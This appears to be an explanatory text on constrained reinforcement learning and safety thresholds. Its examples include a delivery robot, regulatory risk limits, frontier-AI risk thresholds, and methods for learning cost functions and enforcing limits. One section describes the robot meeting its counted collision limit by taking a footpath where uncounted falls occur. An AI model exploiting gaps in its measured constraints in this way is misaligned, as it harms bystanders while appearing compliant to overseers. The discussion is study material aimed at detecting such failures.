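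The alternative is a single threshold of 1% on the sum of the three probabilities. Every policy that meets the separate limits also meets this one, so the best reward under the pooled threshold is at least as high. But the pooled threshold also allows a policy that hits a person on 0.9% of trips and property on 0.1%, which is nine times the separate limit for hitting people. The operator could count a person as ten units of property damage, but that brings back the exchange rates that separate thresholds avoid.

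Koessler and colleagues report that US regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, the regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but the risk from toxic release alone can now be more than three times its old limit. Pooling is easier to defend here than in the robot's case, because the three dangers can do the same kind of harm to people, and someone who lives near the launch site has little reason to care which one causes it.

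### Relaxing a threshold at a stated price

Sometimes a designer has a level in mind but does not know whether it is feasible, or what it will cost. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat the chosen threshold as a starting point that training may relax at a price set in advance. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the method to reinforcement learning. With a single constraint, the problem becomes

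maximise J_r(π) − h(u) over policies π and relaxations u

subject to J_c(π) ≤ d + u

where d is the original threshold, u is the amount of relaxation, and h(u) is its price. The price rises faster as u grows, while the benefit of further relaxation stays the same or shrinks. The best relaxation is where the two balance, so that the next small increase in u would cost as much as it earns. The amount it earns is the Lagrange multiplier.

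For the delivery robot, suppose the initial threshold d is 1% and the penalty for raising it by u is 10,000u². The penalty grows at a rate of 20,000u, which equals the multiplier of 114.3 when u is about 0.57%. The threshold becomes 1.57%, and the reward rises from 6.57 to 7.22, or to 6.90 after subtracting the penalty.

The method also works if the original threshold is impossible to meet. If the robot has to deliver and the operator asks for a risk of at most 0.2%, ordinary constrained training has no solution. With the same penalty on relaxation, the method raises the threshold to 0.77%. This is higher than the 0.5% needed to make the problem feasible, because at 0.5% further relaxation still adds more reward than penalty. A penalty of 30,000u² would have stopped the threshold at 0.5%.

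The threshold also depends on how the price grows with u. Hounie and colleagues show that a price proportional to u is equivalent to a fixed penalty when the policy's cost is at or above the original threshold. The robot's threshold then rises all the way to 4% if the price is below the break-even penalty of 114.3, and stays at 1% if the price is above it.

When each training example has its own constraint, the shape of the penalty for relaxing constraints also determines which ones are relaxed. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses a penalty proportional to the relaxation, which tends to relax the constraints on only a few examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, shows that a quadratic penalty relaxes constraints more where enforcing them would worsen the objective more.

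Ding and colleagues tested their resilient method on the patrol task from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, starting with time requirements that no policy could meet. Their algorithms relaxed the two regions' requirements by different amounts, depending on how difficult each was to meet. On a larger map, a standard method given impossible requirements produced a policy that neglected the main area, while the resilient method's policy covered all three areas.

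Hounie and colleagues consider it natural to relax difficult constraints more. That is sensible for a patrol schedule but awkward for safety, because "difficult" here means that meeting the constraint sacrifices a lot of reward. If parcels on the fast route earn 12 instead of 10, the robot's multiplier rises to 171.4 and the relaxed threshold rises from 1.57% to 1.86%, although the yard is no safer. An operator might accept this for a noise limit, but a limit meant to protect people from the operator's commercial interests should not loosen when those interests grow.

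### Who bears the accepted risk?

The calculations so far count collisions regardless of who is hit. Suppose the fleet meets its target of one serious collision a year, and one serious collision in 100 is fatal. If all the collisions happen in a yard where ten people work, each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year. That is the UK limit of tolerable risk for workers, and ten times the limit for the public. If the same collisions are spread evenly over 100,000 pedestrians, the fleet's expected cost is the same, but each person's annual risk is 1 in 10 million, well inside the broadly acceptable region.

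Regulators often set separate limits for this reason. Koessler and colleagues distinguish individual risk thresholds, which limit one person's chance of death, from societal ones, which limit the chance that a single event kills a group of people. US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits on risk to especially vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons. A CMDP can similarly have a separate cost function and threshold for each group, such as yard workers and pedestrians. Each extra limit usually lowers the achievable reward because it rules out more policies.

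A higher limit for workers than for the public also needs a justification. One is that workers are paid and can refuse the job, while a passer-by has not agreed to the risk. This argument is weaker for people in the yard who work for another company, because they face a worker's risk without benefiting from faster deliveries.

Koessler and colleagues note that the choice of criterion reflects an ethical view that people rarely make explicit. Risk thresholds draw most heavily on utility, because they weigh total harms against total benefits. A rule based on rights might instead require the consent of everyone exposed, whatever the benefit to others. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that people must balance safety against the benefits they would give up for it, but adds that society may want to control risks it considers unfair. A risk can be low on average and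 still raise that concern if the same ten people always bear it.

Who sets the threshold also matters. The operator keeps the reward from the fast route while other people suffer the collisions, so it has a reason to prefer a loose threshold. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set such thresholds, and that public consultation can give the people affected a say.

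### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues write mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and decisions such as whether to release one. A risk threshold for these models would limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and the developer must add safety measures once a model has it.

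They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. The company would then test for that level of ability. Risk thresholds may also inform release decisions directly, but they should not be the sole basis for either capability thresholds or release decisions until risk estimates become more reliable.

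The case for this approach is that capabilities are only a proxy for harm. Without a common measure of risk, a company might unknowingly accept far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the acceptable level before estimating the risk also makes it harder for the company to accept whatever estimate it gets.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. A delivery company can count collisions over many trips, but large-scale harm from frontier AI has few precedents, so the estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. This leaves companies room to produce low estimates to meet a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require outside assessors and separate estimates for each step towards a harm. General-purpose models also have so many uses that someone must decide which consequences count. A threshold for harm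 within 12 months could also miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on capabilities. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", but they were capability thresholds by Koessler and colleagues' definition because they did not specify a likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

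A numerical limit would also need a baseline. For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that a model causes. But that increase could be measured against a world without current AI systems, or against one that already includes competitors' models. If companies may also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

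## What if nobody can write down the cost function?

A threshold limits only what the cost function counts. Suppose the delivery robot's cost function records a collision whenever the bumper registers contact, and the robot finds a third route, along a crowded footpath. Pedestrians usually get out of the way in time, so the bumper registers contact on only 0.8% of trips. But on another 5% of trips, somebody falls while jumping aside, and the cost function doesn't count these falls.

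| Route | Reward per trip | Collisions (counted) | Falls (not counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through the yard | 10 | 4% | 0% |
| Slow, round the yard | 6 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Footpath | 9 | 0.8% | 5% |

With a threshold of 1%, the best policy takes the footpath on 15 trips out of 16 and the yard on the other. It earns 9.06 per trip, and its counted risk is exactly 1%. But somebody falls on 4.7% of trips, which the cost function doesn't count, so the robot knocks into people or makes them fall more often than if it always drove through the yard. If the cost function included falls, the footpath's risk would be 5.8%. Since the footpath also earns less than the yard, the robot would never use it.

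Tightening the threshold can make this worse. At 0.8%, the robot takes the footpath every time and the fall rate rises to 5%. Falls stop completely only when the threshold is lowered to 0.5%.

### The objection and the reply

The robot has met its specification, and alignment researchers' main complaint about constraints is that this can happen. Alignment is the problem of getting an agent to behave as its users intend, and a common cause of failure is a reward function that looks right but isn't. A constrained agent usually needs cost functions too, and these can be wrong in the same way. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints therefore only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost functions.

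They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, with the same techniques used for rewards. They conjecture that "don'ts" carry over to new tasks better than "dos". They also expect that separating costs from rewards will make safety requirements easier to learn, because learning algorithms tend to need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem.

Several methods now learn cost functions from people, so this part of the reply is right. But a learned cost function can also miss the falls if nothing in the data reveals them, so the kind of data people provide matters a great deal.

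### Learning from demonstrations

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines its subject as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they obey. The main clue to a constraint is reward that an expert passes up. If couriers paid per parcel never take a quicker footpath, there is probably a rule against using it.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm based on this clue, which requires a known reward function, demonstrations and a set of candidate cost functions.

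1. Start with any candidate cost function.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding the expert's own expected cost under that function.
3. Look for a candidate under which the policies trained so far cost much more than the expert. It will penalise whatever they do for reward that the expert doesn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that performs best on demonstrations held back for checking.

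Nobody has to state a threshold, because the expert's behaviour sets it. If the true cost function is among the candidates, then with enough rounds the method finds a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert, with at most slightly more true cost. The robot may therefore be as unsafe as the couriers it learns from.

The weakness is that an expert leaves many harmless things undone. A courier who always turns left at a junction may have no objection to turning right. Kim and colleagues showed the effect with a simulated ant robot crossing a maze. The robot could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were. From demonstrations of one task, it learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and combining the results also failed. A single network that learned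 from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

Exact recovery is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues' condition for it requires as many suitably different optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions. Even a five-by-five grid with four moves would require 100. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal. If new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, enough tasks will make the robot about as safe as the experts on average.

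### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a constraint from people's judgements of recorded episodes.

1. People compare two episodes and say which is safer. They also label each one safe or unsafe.
2. A neural network assigns a cost to every step, and these add up to a total Ĉ for the episode. Training adjusts the network to make the answers likely under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons: P(A judged safer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B))).
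3. The method treats each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose cost is zero. Safe episodes should therefore score below zero and unsafe ones above it.
4. A standard Lagrangian algorithm trains the policy to keep its expected learned cost at or below zero.

In step 2, a model can rank every pair correctly while giving a terrible crash only a slightly higher cost than a scrape. True costs often have a long tail, because one accident tends to lead to others, so the model underestimates the mean and the policy takes too much risk. Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above some positive number δ rather than just above zero. During training, people label a few new episodes, and the method adjusts δ if the share it predicts to be unsafe differs from the share that people label unsafe.

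They tested the new method on six simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. Its average true cost was below the limit in all six, while the standard Bradley–Terry model's cost exceeded the limit in five. In the Goal task, where a robot drives to targets among obstacles, the limit was 20. The new method's cost was 18.5, the standard model's was 27.0, and the cost for an agent given the true cost function was 20.7. Rewards were almost equal, between 23.4 and 24.3. Without the labels collected during training, the new method's cost rose to 22.7.

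Li and colleagues assume the feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, which is hard for people to achieve when judging near misses. Their learned costs can also be negative, so very safe trips can offset unsafe ones.

### Learning from a verdict on each episode

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) requires even less from people, who only have to accept or reject episodes. The difficulty is working out which steps led to a rejection.

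The network reads an episode one step at a time and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is acceptable. If a four-step trip has the factors 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, that probability is 50%, and only the third step lowers it. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the verdicts.

The method then uses the negative logarithm of each factor as a cost, which turns the product into a sum. For at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, it requires

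expected total of the learned costs ≤ −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105

This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the mean of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the mean. It is also an ordinary threshold on expected cost, so standard algorithms apply. The operator still has to choose the 90%, because the people who judge the episodes decide only what counts as acceptable, not how often the robot may fall short of it.

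Low and colleagues generated verdicts from a limit of 25 on the true cost, which the agent never saw. The trained policies met this limit in all eight tasks of the main comparison, with average costs between 11.3 and 24.1. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the threshold exceeded the limit in five of the eight, even though it had more labelled episodes. In a small trial with a human judge, their method outperformed the other methods that learned from feedback, using 100 labelled episodes per training run.

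*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the threshold is known and that each step is either safe or unsafe. A judge marks a segment of an episode as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and every step in the segment inherits the label. The method then treats a step as unsafe if it appears in unsafe segments more often than in safe ones. Safe steps that tend to precede accidents also get labelled unsafe, so with enough feedback the learned cost errs on the side of caution. This caution can greatly reduce reward. In Li and colleagues' version of the Goal task, the method had a cost of only 8.2 against the limit of 20, but its reward was 5.8 instead of 23.4.

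### Learning from written rules

A company may already have written safety requirements. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a mapping that turns a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost function. It also proposes a way to learn costs from examples of good and bad behaviour.

Their experiment tests only the learning from examples. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid with one dangerous square, and a second dangerous square appears partway through training. After the change, the agent with learned costs entered dangerous squares an average of 1.52 times per episode, compared with 2.59 for an agent without a constraint and 1.86 for one with hand-written costs. All three reached the goal safely in only about a fifth of episodes, and the results varied widely over ten trials. A version built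 on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a dangerous square, but it also reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. With hand-written costs, the same model reached the goal in 90% of episodes and hardly ever entered a dangerous square. An agent can avoid danger without making progress toward the goal, so zero violations are weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

### Why the cost and the threshold cannot be separated

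Suppose an operator doubles every cost and also doubles the threshold. The expected total cost of any policy π becomes 2J_c(π), and

2J_c(π) ≤ 2d exactly when J_c(π) ≤ d

Doubling both the cost function and the threshold leaves the feasible policies and the best policy unchanged, and halves the Lagrange multiplier. For the same reason, "one unit per collision, at most 0.01 per trip" and "100 units per collision, at most 1 per trip" are the same specification. They always lead to the same behaviour, so data about behaviour cannot distinguish them.

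A learned threshold therefore can't be interpreted without its cost function. Li and colleagues use this freedom to fix the threshold at zero and adjust the cost function to compensate. Chirra and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by allowing only costs of 0 and 1, which fixes the unit.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the cost and the threshold are used together. A worse one arises when different cost functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose couriers drive through the yard on one trip in seven. They may be keeping their overall collision risk to 1%, or they may have a rule against using the yard more than one time in seven. Both explanations fit, and a robot that learns either will copy the couriers exactly as long as conditions stay the same. If the yard becomes busier and the collision risk there doubles to 8%, a robot that learned the collision limit will cut its yard trips to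 one in 15, while one that learned the yard limit will still make one trip in seven through the yard, and its overall risk will rise to 1.57%.

Demonstrations from a day when the yard was busy would help, but more data like the existing demonstrations would not. Low and colleagues describe their learned costs as surrogates useful for control, and do not claim to have recovered the true costs.

### Do "don'ts" transfer?

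Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, tested Ray and colleagues' conjecture fairly directly. Their method draws boxes around the speeds, accelerations and distances that occur in demonstrations and forbids everything outside them. It then drops the rules that an agent in training rarely breaks. They used two simulated robots, Point and Car, which had to drive to a goal or push a box to one while avoiding hazards.

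| Constraints learned from | Then used for | Reward | True cost | Reward with the target's own constraints | True cost with the target's own constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, Goal | Car, Goal | 4.9 | 35.1 | 15.1 | 33.7 |

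The learned constraints transferred poorly to a new task. Those from the pushing task were so strict that the robot hardly reached any goals, while those from the goal task were so loose that the true cost doubled. The true constraint was the same in both tasks, but the learned constraints depended too much on the task they were learned from. Poor demonstrations may be part of the reason, since the experts were trained agents that struggled with pushing even when they knew the true costs. Baert and colleagues found that transfer between robots on the same task worked better, although the cost rose by almost half in one direction and the reward fell by two-thirds in the other.

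Chirra and colleagues had more success with a new robot. They learned costs on Point and reused them, without further feedback, to train a different robot, Doggo. In the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 with the transferred costs and 1.45 with the true ones, and its true cost was 37.3 against a limit of 40. They had left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the learned cost function so that it depended only on the surroundings.

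*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) suggests why a learned constraint depends on the robot. Experts avoid failures and every state from which failure has become inevitable, and the learned constraint covers all of those states. The states from which failure is inevitable differ between machines. For example, a bicycle courier two metres from a wall may be able to stop in time when a heavy robot moving at the same speed could not.

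*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives a theoretical argument for transferring costs. It compares a learned cost function with a learned correction to the reward. Different rewards or dynamics in the new environment can outweigh the correction, just as a higher reward for parcels outweighed the delivery robot's fixed penalty. A learned cost function still protects wherever the critical regions of the two environments overlap, but it needs more data. The paper's bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

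So there is some support for reusing learned costs on a new robot, and a good reason to prefer them to learned penalties. But Ray and colleagues had new tasks in mind, and for those, Baert and colleagues' results count against the conjecture.

### When the threshold itself is uncertain

Sometimes the designer knows what to measure but not how much of it is acceptable. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug whose safe limits nobody knows yet.

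In their model, the agent receives a noisy reading of the threshold at each step, along with the reward and the cost. It averages the recent readings and calculates a margin of error, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. A pessimistic agent sets its cost limit at the estimate minus the margin, and an optimistic one at the estimate plus the margin. (Zuo and He write their constraints as minimum scores, so their signs are the other way round.)

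Suppose the delivery robot, with only its original two routes, estimates a threshold of 1% with a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Under the pessimistic limit of 0.6%, it can take the fast route on one trip in 35 and earns 6.11 per trip. Under the optimistic limit of 1.4%, it can take the fast route on about one trip in four and earns 7.03. Four times as many readings would halve the margin and raise the pessimistic limit to 0.8%.

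Zuo and He prove that with either choice, the total violation over T episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to √T. The bound on the total is therefore about ten times as high for 10,000 episodes as for 100, and the bound on the average per episode is about a tenth as high. Even the pessimistic agent may still breach the limit during learning, and episodes below the limit can cancel out episodes above it in the total.

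The larger difficulty is finding a source for the readings, because no instrument measures how many collisions are acceptable. A drug trial, by comparison, can measure how well patients tolerate a dose. If the readings are opinions, their average converges to the average opinion of the people asked, which may differ a lot from the opinion of those who use the yard.

### What would catch the falls?

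Most of the tools from earlier sections would not help with the footpath, because they rely on the bumper. A million test trips would only confirm that the counted risk is 1%. A limit on the worst 5% of trips would be based on the same collisions. A 1% limit applied anew at every point of the trip would rule out the yard and send the robot along the footpath every time.

Demonstrations would help if the couriers avoid the footpath even though it is quicker, but not if they cycle along it, perhaps warning pedestrians with a bell that the robot doesn't have.

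People who watch whole trips are more likely to notice the falls. Falls occur on 4.7% of trips, so a reviewer who watches 60 random trips has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one, provided the recordings show the pedestrians and not just the bumper log. Chirra and colleagues select episodes for review by looking for states that are new to the judge, so a reviewer would see the first footpath trips. But the method stops selecting footpath trips once the footpath is familiar, so it could miss falls that begin later, such as when the pavement ices over. The reward is a warning sign that takes less work to check. An operator who expects 6.57 per trip and gets 9.06 should find out how the robot is earning the extra reward.

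Some harms do not appear in any recording. If older residents stop using the footpath because of the robots, falls may become rarer, and every trip will look safer.

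## How does an agent learn to stay below a threshold?

The delivery robot's best policy took only a few lines of algebra to find because the operator already knew the risk of each route. A learning agent starts without those figures. It has to try actions, estimate reward and cost from the results, and adjust its policy, and every estimate contains some error. In a simulator, breaches during training harm nobody and only the final policy matters, but in a real yard, collisions during training count as much as any others.

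### Starting from the safest policy

Geibel and Wysotzki combine reward and risk in a single score,

ξ × expected reward − risk

and let their algorithm find the weight ξ:

1. Set ξ to 0, so that reward has no influence, and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds the threshold, the operator finds out at the start that the threshold may be impossible to meet.
2. Raise ξ slightly and continue learning from the existing estimates.
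3. Stop when the risk rises above the threshold, and keep the best policy that met it.

The agent estimates future reward and future risk separately for each action in each state, so it can compare the risk with the threshold at any time. Each action's score is ξ times the reward minus the risk. Dividing the score by ξ gives reward minus risk/ξ, so 1/ξ is a penalty per error. The algorithm starts with an infinite penalty (ξ = 0) and gradually lowers it by raising ξ.

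A delivery robot that has to deliver would first learn the slow route and switch to the fast route once ξ passed 0.00875, which corresponds to the break-even penalty of 114.3. The risk would then jump to 4%, so the algorithm would go back to the slow route and a reward of 6. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies without random choices, partly because such policies make the agent more predictable. In this case, the robot gets 0.57 fewer points per trip because of that restriction.

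In their tank experiment, a controller must keep the outflow near 0.8 without letting the tank get too full or too empty. They compared their algorithm with a mathematical programming method that Pu Li, Wendt and co-authors published in 2002. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

| Controller | Accepted risk 10% | Accepted risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
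| Mathematical programming, fixed schedule | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The learned figures are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Learning gave the best controller in both columns, but mainly because that controller had access to the tank level. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one was better at 20% and worse at 10%. Learning has the advantage of needing no equations for the tank and no particular distribution for the inflow, but Geibel and Wysotzki can't guarantee a controller's risk in advance and have to measure it after training.

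### The primal-dual loop

Most later algorithms let the penalty move in both directions. They are called primal-dual methods because they update both the policy (the primal variable) and the Lagrange multiplier λ (the dual variable). Each round has three steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, and estimate its expected reward J_r and expected cost J_c.
2. Change the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c.
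3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where d is the threshold and α is a step size.

The last step raises the multiplier after a breach and lowers it when the cost is below the threshold. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a multiplier of 100 and a step size of 500, and in each round finds the best route for the current multiplier. The table shows the risk of the route it chooses in each round.

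| Round | Multiplier | Route | Collision risk | Change to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Fast | 4% | +15 |
| 2 | 115 | Slow | 0.5% | −2.5 |
| 3 | 112.5 | Fast | 4% | +15 |
| 4 to 9 | 127.5, falling to 115 | Slow | 0.5% | −2.5 each round |
| 10 | 112.5 | Fast | 4% | +15 |

From round 3 onward, the pattern repeats every seven rounds. The average risk over a cycle is (4% + 6 × 0.5%)/7, which is exactly 1%, and the average reward is 6.57. These are the figures for the best policy. The reason is that every change to the multiplier equals α times that round's excess over the threshold, so if the multiplier ends a cycle where it began, the excesses add up to zero. More generally, after T rounds

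average excess ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (αT)

so the average excess cannot stay above zero in the long run unless the multiplier grows without limit.

But the robot never learns the best policy. In six rounds out of seven it is too cautious, and in the seventh its risk is four times the threshold. An operator who stops training at a random moment has a one-in-seven chance of getting a robot that always drives through the yard. If the operator saves the policies from one full cycle and picks one at random for each trip, the robot takes the fast route one time in seven, which is the best rate. This is easy with two routes, but it becomes awkward when the operator has to store thousands of neural networks.

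A smaller step size does not make breaches rarer. With a step of 50, the multiplier rises by 1.5 and falls by 0.25, so the robot still needs six slow rounds for each fast one. Starting from a multiplier of zero, the robot also takes the fast route for 77 rounds before it first switches, compared with eight rounds for a step of 500. If each round has 1,000 trips, those eight rounds already lead to about 320 collisions, while the threshold allows 80.

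### Do cautious rounds make up for breaches?

Whether the robot's run counts as a success depends on how one adds up the breaches. If J_t is the expected cost of the policy in round t, there are two common totals:

weak violation = Σ (J_t − d)

strong violation = Σ max(J_t − d, 0)

In the weak total, rounds below the threshold cancel out rounds above it. Over 7,000 rounds of the repeating pattern, the robot's weak violation is zero, but its strong violation is 1,000 × 0.03, or 30, and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Theorists also measure regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best feasible policy, in both ways. Weak regret can be low just because the agent sometimes earns extra reward by breaching the threshold.

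Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, prefer the strong versions because a self-driving car cannot make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe later. This is a good reason not to rely on the weak violation alone, but it does measure how many more collisions there were than the operator had agreed to accept. With 1,000 trips per round, the robot has about 70 collisions in each cycle of 7,000 trips, the same number as if it had followed the best policy throughout, so the weak violation is zero. The strong violation matters to people who work in the yard during a fast round, and to an operator who has to choose one policy at the end.

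Theorists usually try to prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so that the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. According to Stradi and colleagues, Efroni and co-authors achieved strong bounds proportional to √T in 2020, but only by solving linear programmes, which is slow in practice. The faster primal-dual method from Efroni and co-authors had only weak bounds. In 2024, Müller and co-authors proved strong bounds of about T^0.93 for a primal-dual method, and Stradi and colleagues then reduced this to about √T. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, these two bounds are about 5,200 and 100.

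In Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, the multiplier is zero if the estimated cost is within the threshold and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the thresholds. The effect is similar to penalizing only the excess over the threshold, for which any sufficiently large factor gives the right policy. The algorithm changes the policy itself gradually, using a method designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

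The formula requires rewards between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, L is 1, and ρ is 0.005 because the slow route is half a percentage point below the limit. If we divide the rewards by ten to fit the scale, the larger multiplier is 400, or 4,000 in the original points. The algorithm requires ρ as an input before it starts, and it can handle a finite list of states but not camera images.

### Constrained policy optimisation

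*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training within the threshold, whereas the primal-dual loop guarantees this only once it has converged. At each update, CPO solves a small constrained problem and calculates a new multiplier instead of carrying one over from the previous round.

To do this, CPO has to predict the cost of a policy that it has not tried. The exact relation between the costs of an old policy π and a new one π′ is

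J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[A_c(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

The cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. The average is over the actions that π′ takes in the states that π′ visits. The agent has no data about those states yet, so CPO uses the states that π visited. For a small change in policy, the difference is small. Each update therefore solves the problem:

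maximise the average reward advantage of π′

subject to J_c(π) + (average cost advantage of π′) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π′, π) ≤ δ

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in their action probabilities. The limit δ on D defines a trust region around the old policy, within which the predictions should be reasonably accurate. If errors have pushed the cost so high that no policy in this region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

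Suppose the delivery robot starts on the slow route. CPO would raise the share of fast trips a little at a time and stop at one in seven, where the predicted risk reaches 1%. Because the robot makes only one decision per trip, this prediction is exact when the risks of both routes are known, and the robot would never breach the threshold. In practice, CPO has to estimate the risks from data, and errors in the estimates would lead to breaches. At one fast trip in seven, a batch of 1,000 trips contains ten collisions on average, but four to 16 is normal. After a batch with only four, CPO would underestimate the risk and raise the share of fast trips further.

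For longer tasks, there is also the error from using the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is far too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it allows a cost of 14 above the threshold. To reduce this to 0.01 with the same ε, δ would have to be about five billionths, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next.

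To add a safety margin in practice, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost at each step by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their experiments, simulated robots had to either run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO generally kept the cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method with equivalent policy updates often corrected too much or too little. For example, when a four-legged "ant" robot learned to run after about 350 updates, its cost rose sharply because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but sometimes greatly reduced its reward.

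### What Safety Gym found in 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues reported the opposite result. They had built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained algorithms. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a flat surface, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty with safety constraints, which makes 18 tasks. Depending on the task, the robot should keep out of marked areas and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot rely on memorising a safe path.

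A step counts as 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, three times per task.

They compared CPO with Lagrangian (primal-dual) versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that limit how much each update changes the policy. The table shows averages over the 18 tasks at the end of training, relative to unconstrained PPO. The breach is the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit, or zero if it meets the limit.

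| Algorithm | Return | Breach | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but its excess cost was still 59% of unconstrained PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaches the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO did badly by their rule. Someone might still prefer CPO's balance of return and cost, but they would not be treating the limit as a threshold.

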